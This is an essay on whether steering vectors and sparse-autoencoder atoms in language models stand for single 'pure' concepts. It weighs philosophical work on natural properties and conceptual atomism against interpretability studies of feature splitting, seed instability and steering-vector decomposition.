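Suppose a network stores "hot" along one axis and "rainy" along the other. The Minnesotan days are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the other days are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both pairs average to (0, 0), so the difference of means for "Minnesotan" is the zero vector. A linear probe also fails, because its score $w \cdot a + b$ averages to $b$ over each pair, so it can't be positive for both Minnesotan days and negative for both of the others. The same is true of "matching", the property that the red square and the blue circle shared.

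This network does favour one vocabulary, because a linear reader can pick up "rainy" but not "Minnesotan". However, another network could store "hot" and "Minnesotan" along its two axes, and then "rainy" would be the difficult one. A network could also compute the product and store it along a third axis. The four kinds of day would then be at

$$(1,1,1),\quad (1,-1,-1),\quad (-1,1,-1),\quad (-1,-1,1).$$

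These are the corners of a regular tetrahedron, and swapping any two axes leaves the set of corners unchanged. A linear probe can now read all three properties equally well. If the four kinds of day are equally common, these activations don't show which two properties the network started with. To find out, we would have to look at its weights or earlier layers.

Some philosophers reply to Miller that the old and new words don't describe the same possibilities. In the old words, cold, rainy and windy weather is one step away from today's weather, but its supposed translation into the new words is three steps away. If a possibility's neighbours are part of what makes it that possibility, the translation is wrong.

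The encyclopedia connects this reply to Peter Gärdenfors's proposal that genuine properties are convex regions of a space of qualities, meaning that anything between two members is also a member. "Rainy" is convex, but "Minnesotan" isn't, because some days between a hot, rainy one and a cold, dry one aren't Minnesotan. Convexity is a promising test for activations because invertible linear maps preserve it, so the result doesn't depend on the choice of axes. But "hot and rainy" is also convex, so the test can exclude gerrymandered properties like "Minnesotan" but not ordinary compounds.

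There is also a more general worry that if the choice of a space is a matter of taste, as this reply suggests, people with different vocabularies can't compare how close their theories are to the truth. To avoid this, one has to hold that some vocabularies really are better than others.

### Natural properties and natural kinds

David Lewis held that any class of things, however miscellaneous, is a property. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, Lewis (1983) wrote that "Properties carve reality at the joints -- and everywhere else as well." He therefore singled out a minority of properties as natural. Things that share a natural property resemble each other, and natural properties are the ones relevant to what things can cause. For example, green is more natural than grue, which applies to things examined before a certain time if they are green and to all other things if they are blue.

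Lewis argues that simplicity means nothing unless we restrict the vocabulary. For any theory, however complicated, we can introduce a predicate *F* that applies to everything if the theory is true and to nothing if it is false. We can then state the whole theory as "Everything is *F*". SAEs have a similar problem. If a dictionary had a separate atom for every activation in the data, each activation would need only one atom. This dictionary would be as sparse as possible, but it would not show what the activations have in common.

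The idea of natural properties is harder to apply to the concepts in a language model. Lewis expected physicists to discover the perfectly natural properties, and "formality" won't be one of them, so we need degrees of naturalness. Lewis proposed that a property is more natural if it has a shorter definition in perfectly natural terms. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on natural properties, Theodore Sider objected that many of the properties we care about, such as green and grue, may have only infinitely long definitions, which would make them equally natural. In that case, definition length is also unlikely to tell us whether "dog" or "greyhound" is more natural.

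Naturalness isn't the same as simplicity, either. The philosopher David Armstrong, whose theory of universals inspired Lewis, believed in only a sparse set of universals, but he accepted conjunctive ones such as golden-and-round.

To show that a learned vector is pure, a realist about natural properties would therefore need a measure of naturalness that works for everyday concepts, and evidence that training leads networks to give the more natural concepts their own vectors. Alternatively, we could apply Lewis's criteria to the network's internal states and treat a direction as natural if activations that share it have similar effects on later layers. We can test that, but it would tell us about the direction's role in the network rather than what it represents. For example, a direction that counts how often the network has repeated some step could have a well-defined role in the computation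 without standing for any simple property of the text.

In his account of natural kinds, W. V. Quine argues that a learner's standard of similarity must be in some sense innate (quoted in the encyclopedia article *Natural kind*). An animal rewarded for responding to a red circle will respond more readily to a pink ellipse than to a blue triangle. Without a prior sense of which things are similar, every new stimulus would seem equally similar to the animal, and it could never form a habit.

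Networks have something comparable, since their architecture, starting weights and training method all affect how they extend a pattern to new cases. We could train a network to respond to red circles and see what else it responds to. The result would count as a kind only if the network's standard of similarity were reasonably stable across tasks. Even then, the kind might not be simple. The pink ellipse resembles the red circle in both colour and shape, so the animal's response doesn't show whether colour, shape or both matter. The same problem applies to differences. *The Deleuzian Representation Hypothesis* (Cornet, Besançon and Le Borgne, 2025) uses differences between activations to find concepts, but two activations can differ in several respects at once.

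### Concepts without parts

Jerry Fodor thought that most lexical concepts, roughly those we express with a single word, have no parts. One of his main arguments is that attempts to define these concepts keep failing. "To paint a wall" seems to mean covering it with paint. But if a paint factory explodes and covers a nearby wall with paint, nobody has painted the wall. We could add that a person has to do the covering, but painters who dip their brushes into paint cover the bristles with it, and they aren't painting the brushes.

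Fodor also argued that a concept can't be a list of typical features. A goldfish is a typical pet fish, but it is neither a typical pet nor a typical fish. So we can't get the typical features of "pet fish" by combining those of "pet" and "fish", although we understand the phrase by combining the two concepts.

On this view, "dog" and "greyhound" are both simple. Every greyhound is a dog, but that doesn't make "dog" part of the concept "greyhound". The concept "dog" is about dogs because it has a reliable causal connection to them. We may recognise dogs by their fur, shape and barking. Recognising these features is part of the mechanism that connects us to dogs, but the concept doesn't contain them.

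If Fodor is right, a vector for "dog" could be pure even if the network computes it from vectors for fur and barking, because the things that cause a representation are not necessarily its parts. The vector for "Einstein" could also be pure, even if an SAE can split it into atoms for science and Germany.

A standard objection to Fodor's view is that it makes learning a concept hard to explain. If "carburettor" has no parts, we can't acquire it by combining simpler concepts, and at one stage Fodor accepted that most such concepts are innate. The objection is weaker for networks, because training adjusts their weights by small amounts and can produce a new direction without assembling it from older ones.

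To apply atomism to a network, we would need to find a vehicle for "dog" whose parts don't have contents that add up to "dog". The coordinates of a vector don't automatically count as such parts, since they may have no content of their own. The network would also have to reuse that vehicle when it processes phrases like "brown dog", because Fodor thought that we build complex thoughts out of reusable concepts. And we would have to decide how to classify "raptor" and "bird of prey". The first is a word and the second is a phrase, so Fodor's view suggests that the first concept is simple and the second complex. But they apply to the same birds, and a network may well use one vector for both.

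### Features that don't split

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, give a statistical test that doesn't depend on what the concept means. They define a feature as a function that assigns a point in a space of one or more dimensions to each input on which it is active. The feature is reducible if we can rotate and shift this space so that its coordinates fall into two groups, $a$ and $b$, which meet at least one of these conditions:

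- **Separable:** $p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b)$, so knowing $a$ tells you nothing about $b$.
- **Mixture:** $p(a,b) = w\,p_1(a)\,\delta(b) + (1-w)\,p_2(a,b)$, where $0 < w < 1$. This means that $b$ is exactly zero for a fraction $w$ of the inputs, and the two distributions don't overlap.

If no rotation and shift achieves this, the feature is irreducible. Engels and colleagues suggest that latitude and longitude might be separable. Their example of a mixture is "breed of dog", with one axis for each breed. A dog usually has only one breed, so the feature splits into "greyhound", "poodle" and so on. If the training text often mentioned mixed breeds such as labradoodles, the feature might no longer split this way.

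A circle, such as one with the days of the week in order around it, is irreducible because its two coordinates aren't independent, however you rotate it. Knowing one coordinate of a point generally leaves two possible values for the other. Engels and colleagues searched for irreducible shapes by grouping SAE atoms that pointed in similar directions, and found circles for days and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. Their interventions also suggested that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles to do calculations with days and months.

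Real activations don't meet the exact conditions, so Engels and colleagues use two scores. The separability index is the smallest amount of information that $a$ and $b$ share under any rotation. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit into a narrow band around a line. For the days of the week in GPT-2, these were 0.95 bits and 47.5%, which put the feature among the most irreducible of those they tested, although 47.5% is still a large share for a narrow band. Taken literally, the definition would make seven exact points on a circle reducible, because a line through two of them contains two sevenths of the distribution. It is therefore safer to treat irreducibility as a matter of degree.

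The test also doesn't show which parts are right. The balanced set of four coloured shapes is reducible in both ways, since it is separable into colour and shape and is also a mixture along (1, 1) and (1, −1).

The irreducibility test can't show that a single learned vector is pure. A feature with only one coordinate can't have its coordinates divided into two groups, so every one-dimensional feature is trivially irreducible. This includes the amount of "red square" along (1, 1) and the amount of any mixture of long words and politeness that someone has labelled "formality". The test can still provide evidence that several vectors belong together, as with the days of the week.

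### Conjunctions and sums

A compound concept doesn't have to be a sum. Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, represents concepts as regions of activation space instead. Each attribute $m$, such as "can fly", has a direction $d_m$. After a suitable shift of the origin, an object with activation $v$ has the attribute if $v \cdot d_m \geq 0$, a condition that holds on one side of a plane, or in a half-space. A concept with the attributes in a set $Y$ is the intersection of their half-spaces:

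$$R(Y) = \{v : v \cdot d_m \geq 0 \text{ for all } m \in Y\}.$$

Birds of prey fly and hunt, so "bird of prey" is the region where the half-spaces for "fly" and "hunt" overlap.

The sum of the two directions gives a different region. Suppose "fly" and "hunt" are the two axes, with an eagle at (1, 1), a pigeon at (3, −1) and a wolf at (−1, 3). Only the eagle is in both half-spaces, but a probe with weights (1, 1) gives all three animals a score of 2, because a high value on one axis makes up for a low value on the other. No other weights can score the eagle above both the pigeon and the wolf, because it is halfway between them and its score on any linear probe is the average of theirs.

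This problem arises because the strengths vary. When colour and shape were always +1 or −1, the neuron that computed max(0, *x* + *y* − 1) picked out the red square perfectly. A mixed vector can therefore stand in for a conjunction if the strengths of its parts are nearly fixed, but it becomes less reliable as they vary more.

Steering with the sum of two concept vectors can also produce the conjunction of the concepts, even though the sum can't define it. If the directions for "fly" and "hunt" have the same length and aren't opposites, adding enough of their sum will move any activation into the half-spaces for both concepts. So a model that writes about eagles when steered with this sum doesn't necessarily represent "bird of prey" with that vector.

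Xiong's approach draws on formal concept analysis, which treats a concept as a set of objects paired with the set of attributes they all share. On this view, "greyhound" has more attributes than "dog" but fewer members. So "dog" is simpler if we build concepts by adding conditions, and "greyhound" is simpler if we build them by collecting examples.

Xiong tested the theory on three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using concepts from the animal, plant, food, event and cognition categories of the lexical database WordNet. A single direction and threshold for each attribute predicted which objects had it with F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 70% to 83%, compared with 45% to 50% for random directions. This is good evidence that many attributes correspond roughly to half-spaces. Xiong also used the attribute directions to predict which concepts fall under which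 others. In 14 of 15 comparisons, this worked better than a baseline that used simple averages.

The evidence that models represent conjunctions this way is weaker. Xiong scores the conjunction of two concepts by taking the lower of their two scores on each attribute. A bird of prey should score highly on both flying and hunting, but this formula gives it low scores on both, because predators in general don't score highly on flying and birds in general don't score highly on hunting. The formula finds what the two concepts have in common, whereas a conjunction has to meet the conditions of both. Some of the results fit this explanation. The best matches for the conjunction of "dog" and "wolf" included "hound", "puppy" and "terrier", which are dogs but not wolves.

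The theory also needs a list of basic attributes, and WordNet doesn't contain one. Xiong had GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, write the lists. Its attributes for animals include "eat plants" and "eat meats", but also "eat both plants and animals", which looks like a conjunction of the other two.

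## Whether sparse dictionaries find the smallest units

Xiong's theory needed a list of basic attributes, which a language model had to write. A sparse autoencoder produces its own list, so its atoms are the best practical candidates for pure vectors. Many researchers hoped that a large enough dictionary would contain one atom for each of the network's real features.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) say that finding the smallest units would require a set of atoms that is unique, complete (no feature is missing) and atomic (no atom splits into smaller ones). They call such a set canonical.

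### Why sparsity can favour composites

There is a reason to doubt that the atoms are atomic even before we look at a real network. Suppose we train an SAE on the four coloured shapes, with non-negative coefficients and atoms of length 1. One possible dictionary has atoms for red, blue, square and circle. Another has one atom for each whole object. The red square is then

$$(1,1) = 1\,(1,0) + 1\,(0,1) \qquad\text{or}\qquad (1,1) = \sqrt{2}\,\left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2},\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\right).$$

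Both dictionaries have four atoms and rebuild every object perfectly, so only the sparsity penalty can decide between them. The whole objects win, with one active atom instead of two and coefficients that add up to 1.41 instead of 2. This happens even though colour and shape are independent in the data. (The atoms need a fixed length because training could otherwise lower the penalty by making the atoms longer and the coefficients smaller.)

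With more yes-or-no attributes, whole objects save more on the penalty but need many more atoms:

| Attributes | Atoms, separate | Sum of coefficients, separate | Atoms, whole objects | Coefficient, whole objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 8 | 1.73 |
| 10 | 20 | 10 | 1,024 | 3.16 |

Making a dictionary larger can make its atoms less simple, because it may then have room for all 1,024 combinations. If there is room for only some of them, atoms for the common combinations improve sparsity the most. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Martin-Linares and Ling, 2025) gives the example of an atom for "red triangle" that replaces separate atoms for "red" and "triangle" because the two often occur together.

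Many recent SAEs, called TopK SAEs, do not penalize the sum of the coefficients. They keep the *k* largest coefficients for each input and set the rest to zero. Composite atoms are useful there too, since a single atom for "red square" takes up one of the *k* places instead of two, which leaves room for another atom.

### Dictionaries of different sizes

An atom in a small dictionary often corresponds to several more specific atoms in a larger one, which researchers call feature splitting. Leask and colleagues cite an atom for base64, a way of encoding data as text, which split into three atoms in a larger SAE, one active on letters, one on digits and one on encoded ASCII text. The new atoms are narrower, as a breed is narrower than "dog", but they aren't necessarily simpler, so each could still stand for several concepts.

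Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries using a method they call stitching, which adds atoms from a larger SAE to a smaller one. They trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 atoms. If adding an atom lowered the reconstruction error, the atom carried information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rose, the atom duplicated information already in the smaller SAE, so they replaced the old atoms it resembled with the new one. An atom usually lowered the error if its cosine similarity to every atom in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7.

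Of the 1,536 atoms in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 were below this threshold. Adding all of them to the smallest SAE reduced its error by almost 10%. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and the closest atoms in the smallest dictionary had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 to it. So the smallest dictionary is incomplete. The largest probably is too, because the last doubling in size still reduced the mean squared error from 1.21 to 1.14. Two SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 atoms, gave similar results with a lower threshold.

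Some atoms in the larger dictionaries resembled several atoms in the smaller ones, as "blue square" would resemble both "blue" and "square". Composition would explain this, but feature splitting doesn't.

### Taking Einstein apart

Leask and colleagues tested whether atoms are composites by training a second SAE on the atoms of the first. This meta-SAE takes atoms as input instead of activations and rebuilds each one from a smaller dictionary. They used 49,152 atoms from GPT-2 Small and a dictionary of 2,304 parts. Rebuilding an atom took about four parts on average.

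An atom for Albert Einstein split into parts for scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. An atom for rugby split into parts for sports, sports leagues, Ireland, and words starting with R, and one for the Android operating system split into parts for mobile phones, operating systems, and Californian cities. Given descriptions of an atom's parts, the language model GPT-4o-mini picked the right atom from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

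The parts also resembled the atoms of an ordinary SAE of similar size. Replacing each part with the most similar of these atoms and retraining the encoder made the reconstructions only slightly worse. This is good evidence that large dictionaries reuse directions that small ones also find.

It's weaker evidence that "Einstein" is a sum of those parts, because the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the atoms. If the error is spread evenly, a typical atom has a cosine similarity of about 0.74 with its reconstruction, so a large part of the "Einstein" atom could be specific to Einstein.

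Plain red can be treated as a part of red squares and red circles, but they can also be treated as parts of plain red. A meta-SAE favours colours and shapes as the parts because it has to rebuild many atoms from few parts. With three colours and three shapes, for example, six parts can rebuild all nine combinations. That is a sensible way to choose, but it shows which directions are reused rather than what the concept "Einstein" is made of. The vectors for Einstein and other physicists might share a direction just because physicists are similar. A capital E may be part of what GPT-2 computes when it processes the name, but it is hardly part of the concept.

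We also don't know whether the meta-SAE's parts are the smallest ones, since "scientists" might split again with a different dictionary size. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and recommend choosing a dictionary size that suits the task.

### Different seeds, different atoms

We can test whether a dictionary is unique without changing its size. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained several SAEs on the same activations in the same order, varying only the random seed that sets their starting weights.

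Each atom has a direction in the encoder, which detects it, and one in the decoder, which adds it to the reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose paired off the atoms of two SAEs to maximize total similarity, once using the encoders and once using the decoders. They counted an atom as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

Two SAEs for Pythia-160M, with about 33,000 atoms each, shared 42% of their atoms. Two for Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 atoms each, shared only 30%. Even with nine SAEs for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the atoms in any one SAE had no match in the other eight.

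Many of the unshared atoms were hard to interpret, but some had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given this description could tell with 86.5% accuracy which texts activated it. Yet its cosine similarity with its partner in the other SAE was 0.10. So a clear label isn't enough to show that an atom is one of the network's own units.

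Leask and colleagues had found much better agreement, with 94% of atoms matching between GPT-2 SAEs of the same size. But they compared only the decoders and used smaller dictionaries. They also used ReLU SAEs, which penalise the sum of the coefficients and which Paulo and Belrose found to be more stable than TopK SAEs. Paulo and Belrose's most worrying result is that the overlap shrank as dictionaries got larger. We would expect it to grow if larger dictionaries were converging on a true list of features.

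In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 atoms, and counted how often each atom had a close match in the other runs. About 52% of atoms were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5%.

The stable atoms contribute most to the reconstructions and to GPT-2's predictions. Unstable atoms are active less often, so Gerasimov and colleagues removed four of them for every stable one, but this still did much less damage to both. The explanations of the two groups also differed. Those of unstable atoms mentioned substrings 39% of the time and used the word "phrase" 4% of the time, compared with 11% and 32% for stable atoms.

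As a control, they trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. Few of the atoms were stable, but automatic explanations of them could still score well. Stability is therefore better evidence than a high explanation score that an atom reflects something the network learned.

But an atom can be stable across runs and still be a composite. A sparse enough SAE trained on the four coloured shapes would learn the same four whole objects in every successful run.

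### Whether the subspace is the real unit

The unstable atoms share some structure across runs. Gerasimov and colleagues found that they occupy a smaller part of the space than the stable ones, and roughly the same part in every run. The main directions among the unstable atoms of one SAE accounted for much of the variation among those of another. A classifier trained to recognise unstable atoms from their directions in one SAE did almost as well on the other SAEs.

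This suggests that the SAEs find the same region but divide it differently. For example, GPT-2 represents the days of the week as a circle in a plane. One SAE might place its atoms at Monday, Wednesday and Friday, and another at Tuesday, Thursday and Saturday. None of the atoms would match closely, but both sets would span the same plane. In that case, it seems right to treat the plane as the unit and the atoms as arbitrary reference points.

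Gerasimov and colleagues tested a similar explanation on artificial data. They made 100 features in 32 dimensions, with 80 features pointing in generic directions and 20 lying in a single plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features. SAEs recovered the 80 generic features in nearly every run. They recovered the other 20 only about a quarter of the time, although they recovered the plane itself much better.

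However, this experiment also shows that a stable subspace isn't always the real unit. The researchers had put 20 separate features in the plane. The SAEs couldn't identify them, but a further analysis partly recovered them by grouping inputs on which only one unstable atom was active. So when atoms are unstable but their plane is stable, the plane might hold one two-dimensional concept, like the days of the week, or, as here, 20 one-dimensional ones.

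The real subspace is also very large. The unstable atoms had an effective rank, which measures how many dimensions a set of vectors really uses, of 59% to 65% of the available dimensions, compared with about 80% for stable atoms. A subspace that covers more than half of GPT-2's activation space is too large to plausibly stand for one concept. It could contain many small subspaces that are each a unit, but we would still have to find them. Gerasimov and colleagues say that their results don't prove that every unstable atom arises from such an ambiguity.

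### Two explanations from one dictionary

Even if we choose one trained dictionary and ignore all the others, a vector can have several equally short decompositions, as (2, 1) did in the colour and shape example. The same happens with any three atoms that satisfy $d_3 = d_2 - \alpha d_1$ for some positive number $\alpha$, since then

$$d_1 + d_2 = (1+\alpha)\,d_1 + d_3.$$

Both sides are equal in sparsity and accuracy, the two things SAE training measures, but the labels of their atoms can give different explanations.

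This would be harmless if labels were perfect. If $d_1$ is red, $d_2$ is red-square and $d_3$ is square, the vector (2, 1) can be described as either "red, plus a red square" or "very red, plus square", which mean the same thing. But real labels are short summaries that leave out a lot. In a published SAE for Gemma 2, three atoms nearly satisfy the equation, yet one of the two resulting explanations is entirely about symbols and the other is about expressing inability.

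We could break the tie by choosing the smaller sum of coefficients. With atoms of length 1, the coefficients of "red" and "red square" add up to 2.41, while those of "red" and "square" add up to 3. So this rule picks the composite again.

Another option is to choose the explanation with the shortest description, counting the bits needed to record which atoms are active and how strongly. This will usually give a single answer, because typical strengths take fewer bits than unusual ones. It's more principled than counting atoms, but it still doesn't guarantee simple concepts, because "red square" will have a short code if red squares are common enough.

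### Decomposing a steering vector

If we suspect that a steering vector is mixed, the obvious thing to do is to put it through an SAE and read off the parts. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, explain why this goes wrong. They made a vector for corrigibility, a model's willingness to let people correct it, from the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B. They then compared the SAE's decomposition of this vector with its decomposition of the zero vector, which contains nothing at all:

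| Atom | Corrigibility vector | Zero vector |
|---|---|---|
| 4888 | 95.04 | 89.06 |
| 15603 | 36.34 | 35.94 |
| 7589 | 18.89 | 19.80 |
| 2350 | 11.35 | 10.74 |

These are four of the five strongest atoms for each vector. The same two atoms also came first for all six other steering vectors tested, including those for sycophancy and refusal.

This happens because the encoder adds a constant to each atom's score before deciding whether the atom is active. Ordinary activations have a component that is present whatever the text is about, and the constants cancel it. For atom 4888, this component is strongly negative and the constant is +86.20. A steering vector is a difference between activations, so it lacks this common component, and the constant has nothing to cancel. Making the steering vector longer doesn't bring the component back.

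A deeper problem is that a standard SAE cannot output negative coefficients. An atom that is more active on the negative examples should have a negative coefficient in the difference of means, and there can be many such atoms. In the corrigibility data, they made up 51.2% of the atoms that were active on either set of examples. The SAE gives such an atom a coefficient of zero, and it may also give a positive coefficient to an unrelated atom that happens to point the opposite way. For example, atom 14004 was active on the negative examples and should have had a negative coefficient. The SAE instead gave a positive coefficient to atom 3517, which has a cosine similarity of −0.82 with atom 14004 but was rarely active on either set.

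We can't always tell which of these descriptions is right. In the colour and shape example, the vector (1, 0) makes a red object redder and a blue object less blue. If the dictionary has separate atoms for red and blue, the vector adds red in the first case and removes blue in the second. Mayne and colleagues suggest that a steering vector's interpretation may depend on the activation we add it to. If so, we can't say which concepts the vector mixes until we know that activation.

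They also propose avoiding the technical problems by decomposing the positive and negative activations separately and then subtracting the coefficients. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) do something similar in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*. They find the atoms whose average coefficients differ most between the two sets, rebuild the activations using only those atoms, and compute a concept vector from the result.

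They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with six concepts and 50 prompts per concept, and measured success as the increase in the share of outputs that went in the desired direction. Keeping 1,000 atoms raised the average success of difference-of-means vectors from 19.7% to 23.3%, but lowered the average for probe vectors from 17.3% to 13.7%. Zhao and colleagues emphasise the best result for each concept among four numbers of atoms, which looks better. But with only 50 prompts, a single output changes the success rate by two percentage points, so choosing the best of four is likely to exaggerate the benefit.

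Even where filtering helps, the filtered vector is far from pure. It can still combine 1,000 atoms, and because the method adds back whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, it may also contain components that no atom describes.

Hiramatsu and colleagues instead train a new SAE on the differences. They match each positive activation with the most similar negative one, subtract, and learn a small dictionary from the results. This avoids using an SAE on a kind of vector it wasn't trained on. The lack of negative coefficients also matters less, because a direction that means "less of something" can have its own atom. They label each atom by steering the model with it and asking another model what changed.

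Some parts of a vector for unsafe behaviour related to rejecting requests, possibly because models often refuse unsafe requests, so refusals may well be more common in the unsafe data. Removing these parts from the vector changed the model's behaviour in a targeted way. This is better evidence than a plausible label, and it shows that the original vector was mixed in a way that matters for steering. However, the method doesn't show that the parts are pure. A panel of language models chose which atoms to keep and was told to pick non-overlapping concepts, so the final list is tidy partly because of how it was selected.

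### Replies and newer designs

Defenders of SAEs can accept much of this and still argue that a dictionary can be useful without being canonical. Leask and colleagues say so themselves, and *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that SAEs can outperform simple baselines at steering, contrary to an earlier benchmark. Better steering would be a good reason to use SAEs, but we couldn't infer from it whether their atoms are pure, because a composite can also steer a model very well.

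Another reply is that these problems come from how we train SAEs, and that we can train them differently. Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, trains an SAE and a meta-SAE together. If the meta-SAE's reconstruction of atom $d_i$ is $\hat d_i$, the main SAE pays a penalty of

$$p_i = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert d_i - \hat d_i\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ controls how close the reconstruction has to be to count. The penalty is near 1 for atoms that the meta-SAE can easily rebuild from its parts, so training pushes the dictionary away from composites.

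In GPT-2 Large, the penalty reduced the average correlation between atoms' activity by 7.5% and raised the average score for automatic explanations from 0.230 to 0.248, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. These gains are modest, and the reconstruction error rose by 9.3%. A stronger penalty made the atoms' activity more correlated than it was with no penalty.

In Levinson's examples, the atom that split was a disjunction, meaning it covered several alternatives. An atom for the word "too" split into one for "too hot" and one for "me too", and an atom for "let" split into one for each of three uses of the word. The Einstein atom, by contrast, is supposed to be a conjunction of being a scientist, being German and so on. Levinson thinks Einstein may deserve an atom anyway, which suggests that being easy to rebuild isn't always a fault.

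*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) tests a simpler remedy for seed dependence, which is to penalise large weights. In TopK SAEs trained on Pythia-70M, the penalty raised the share of live atoms that reappeared across three seeds from under 2% to about 35%. Among atoms with a valid explanation, it also raised the success rate of steering with a single atom from 6.3% to 13.0%.

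However, about 90% of the atoms died, leaving about 1,700 out of 16,384. The number of shared atoms therefore rose much less than the percentage did, from at most about 330 to roughly 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary, but they didn't compare their SAE with an ordinary one of the same size. Their suspicion fits Paulo and Belrose's finding that overlap shrinks as dictionaries grow. A more stable dictionary may therefore also be less complete.

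Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the atoms from several runs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new SAE of the original size from the atoms that reappeared most often. After a little more training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as a normal SAE. So we may be able to get a more reproducible dictionary without losing much accuracy, although this selection doesn't remove composites that appear in every run.

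After each round of training, Martin-Linares and Ling keep the atoms estimated to contribute most to the network's predictions, fix their encoder directions, and train the rest of the dictionary again. Jedryszek and Crook report that this left a core of 197 atoms out of about 65,000. The core is less independent evidence than agreement between separate runs would be, because each round keeps directions from the one before. But the selection does consider whether the network's output depends on an atom, which reconstruction and sparsity leave out.

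## Whether the parts of a summed vector are causes

Later layers of a network receive only the total, and the atoms are just one way of writing that total as a sum. So it is unclear whether an atom is a cause, even if removing it changes what the network predicts. Philosophers and cognitive scientists argued about a very similar problem around 1990.

The dispute began with a 1988 paper by Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn. People who can think that Jack loves Jill can also think that Jill loves Jack. Fodor and Pylyshyn called this systematicity and explained it with a language of thought, in which the mind rearranges the parts of its symbols as we rearrange the words of a sentence. They argued that neural networks could explain systematicity only by implementing such a language. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky replied that vectors can have parts too, though not in the way sentences do.

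### Coffee without the cup

*Connectionist Languages of Thought* (Lormand, 1991) describes Smolensky's best-known example, a network in which each unit stands for a small feature, such as "upright container", "hot liquid" or "burnt odour". One pattern of active units represents a cup with coffee, and another represents an empty cup. Subtracting the second pattern from the first should leave a representation of coffee.

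In Smolensky's example, subtracting the representation of "cup without coffee" from that of "cup with coffee" leaves a description of coffee in a cup: a hot brown liquid with a burnt odour and curved sides, touching porcelain. The same subtraction for a can of coffee leaves a description of burnt-smelling granules stacked in a cylinder, and for a coffee tree it leaves one of brown beans hanging in mid-air. Smolensky concluded that the network has no single vector for coffee, only a family of similar patterns, and that "cup with coffee" therefore has parts only in an approximate sense.

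Differences of means have a similar problem. The direction for "honesty" can depend on which opposite it is contrasted with, just as the pattern for coffee depends on the container.

Lormand thinks Smolensky mislabelled the patterns. If one unit means "hot liquid" and another means "burnt odour", then together they mean "hot liquid and burnt odour", whatever the context. To represent the liquid, the granules and the beans as the same stuff, the network would need another symbol, which could be an ordinary, context-independent symbol for coffee. Lormand seems right about the example, since the pattern for a cup with coffee wouldn't respond to a cup of coffee beans. But the reply relies on each unit having its own meaning, which we can't assume for the coordinates of a residual stream.

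### Jack loves Jill as a sum

Smolensky's other proposal, tensor products, doesn't need individual units to have meanings. It gives each thing a filler vector and each position in a sentence a role vector. The tensor product of a role and a filler, written $r \otimes f$, contains the product of each entry of $r$ with each entry of $f$. Guarini (1996), in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, represents "Jack loves Jill" as the sum of three such tensor products: Jack as subject, loving as verb and Jill as object.

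To get an example small enough to calculate by hand, we can leave out the verb. Let Jack be (1, 2) and Jill (3, 1), and let the subject role be (1, 1) and the object role (1, −1). Then "Jack loves Jill" is

$$(1,1)\otimes(1,2) + (1,-1)\otimes(3,1) = (1,2,1,2) + (3,1,-3,-1) = (4,3,-2,1).$$

The same calculation gives (4, 3, 2, −1) for "Jill loves Jack". If we had only added the vectors for Jack and Jill, both sentences would have the vector (4, 3), and we couldn't tell who loves whom.

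We can also recover the names from (4, 3, −2, 1). Averaging its two halves gives (1, 2), which is Jack. Subtracting the second half from the first and dividing by two gives (3, 1), which is Jill. Guarini argues that this kind of network guarantees systematicity, because if it can build one of these sentences from its fillers and roles, it can build the other in the same way.

### Fodor and McLaughlin's argument

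Fodor and McLaughlin (1991), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, a paper that first appeared in 1990, deny that such parts can explain anything. Their argument has three premises:

1. A classical symbol can't be present unless its parts are. Anyone who writes "Jack loves Jill" also writes "Jack".
2. A summed vector can be present when the vectors that add up to it are not.
3. What isn't present can't cause anything.

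The parts of a summed vector therefore needn't have any effects, even when the vector does. In our example, the vector (4, 3, −2, 1) contains neither (1, 2) nor (3, 1), and the network might have produced it without computing either.

Fodor and McLaughlin also object that a vector has no unique decomposition. Guarini replies that a sentence doesn't have one either. We could divide "Jack loves Jill" into "Ja", "cklov" and "esJill", and a classical system avoids this only because someone built it to divide sentences at the spaces. In the same way, someone can build a tensor product network to recover fillers and roles. This is a good reply for a network whose fillers and roles we chose, but in a trained language model we are still trying to find them.

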